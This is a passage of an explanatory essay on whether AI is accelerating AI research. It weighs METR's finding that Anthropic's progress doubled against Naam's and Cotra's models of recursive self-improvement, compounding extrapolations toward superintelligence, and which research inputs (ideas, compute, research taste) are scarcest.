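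METR's result makes Naam's range for k, 0.1 to 0.2, look low. A k in that range would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.11 to 1.25 once the pace had settled. That is far below METR's central estimate and slightly below 1.3, the low end of what would not have surprised its staff, although the lowest of its alternative analyses gave only 1.1. Naam's estimate could still be about right if the acceleration was near 1.3 and AI caused only part of it. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong.

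Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, published her extrapolation the day after the assessment appeared. She inferred from the doubling how much AI must be helping each researcher.

1. Capabilities depend on better algorithms and on more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra used a range of two to three times.
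2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and output is proportional to the square root of their product, tripling output with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Doubling it takes four times.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so after several months the help has to be greater still. Cotra put it at perhaps ten times.

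Ten times the labour here means each researcher does everything ten times faster. Hiring nine more people per researcher would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

Cotra noted that her figure is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement only weakly supports her figure, because METR gave the polls little weight and her answer depends heavily on her starting point. With Ord's figure of 1.4, algorithms would have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and labour would have to rise about 3.2-fold in the second step. That step also assumes labour can replace compute fairly easily. If the two were strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could triple output.

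She also wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. In Rodriguez's description of such compounding, Anthropic made two years of progress in the past year and could make the next two years' worth in six months, the two after that in three months, and the two after that in six weeks. If the halving continued, all the steps from the six-month one onward would take twelve months in total, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12.

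That series requires each two years' worth of progress to double the pace again. Anthropic has made that much progress twice since October 2023. The first step took two years, most of which METR used as its baseline, and the second took one year. A loop with k near 0.4 would also halve the time per step once if it had strengthened once and then levelled off, but each later step would then still take one year.

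Naam and Cotra therefore make different assumptions about how a gain in capability affects the next round of research. Each gain makes AI more helpful to researchers but also leaves them with harder problems. Cotra's extrapolation requires the help to grow faster than the difficulty, and Naam expects the opposite. Which of them is right depends on whether r is high enough, and on whether AI does enough of the research for r to matter. METR's assessment bears mainly on the second condition. It suggests that AI already contributes a great deal, which Naam could not have known in September, but it covers too short a time to show how r will change.

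Companies can also choose to lengthen the time that compounding takes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next major model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legal limits on recursive self-improvement. Such a delay would make progress look slower without showing that the loop had weakened.

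### The scarcest input

Ideas for better algorithms do not seem to be running out yet. METR saw no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic and no limit that would stop algorithmic progress within 12 months. If a lack of good ideas had become the main constraint, extra labour should have produced less and less, and doubling the pace would have been hard. But this finding applies only to well-specified tasks over a single year.

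The evidence on compute is less clear. METR found no sign of a serious shortage of data, or of compute for training or experiments, over the same 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so it had little confidence in this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The acceleration also happened without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that researchers can still learn a lot from the experiments they have enough compute to run. That may change if AI multiplies their labour again without a matching increase in compute.

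Research taste, the judgement of which questions to ask and which results to believe, now looks like the scarcest of the three. AI writes much of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but people still set the direction and rescue projects that go wrong. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had the engineering skill and were given the questions, but still did not produce results that the original authors would accept.

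Tests that are quick and easy to run can partly make up for poor research taste. A researcher with poor taste who can try a hundred ideas may do as well as one with good taste who can try only five, if the tests show which ideas worked. AI companies can therefore use compute in place of taste on problems with a reliable score. When the only test is an expert's opinion, the expert's time limits how many ideas can be tested.
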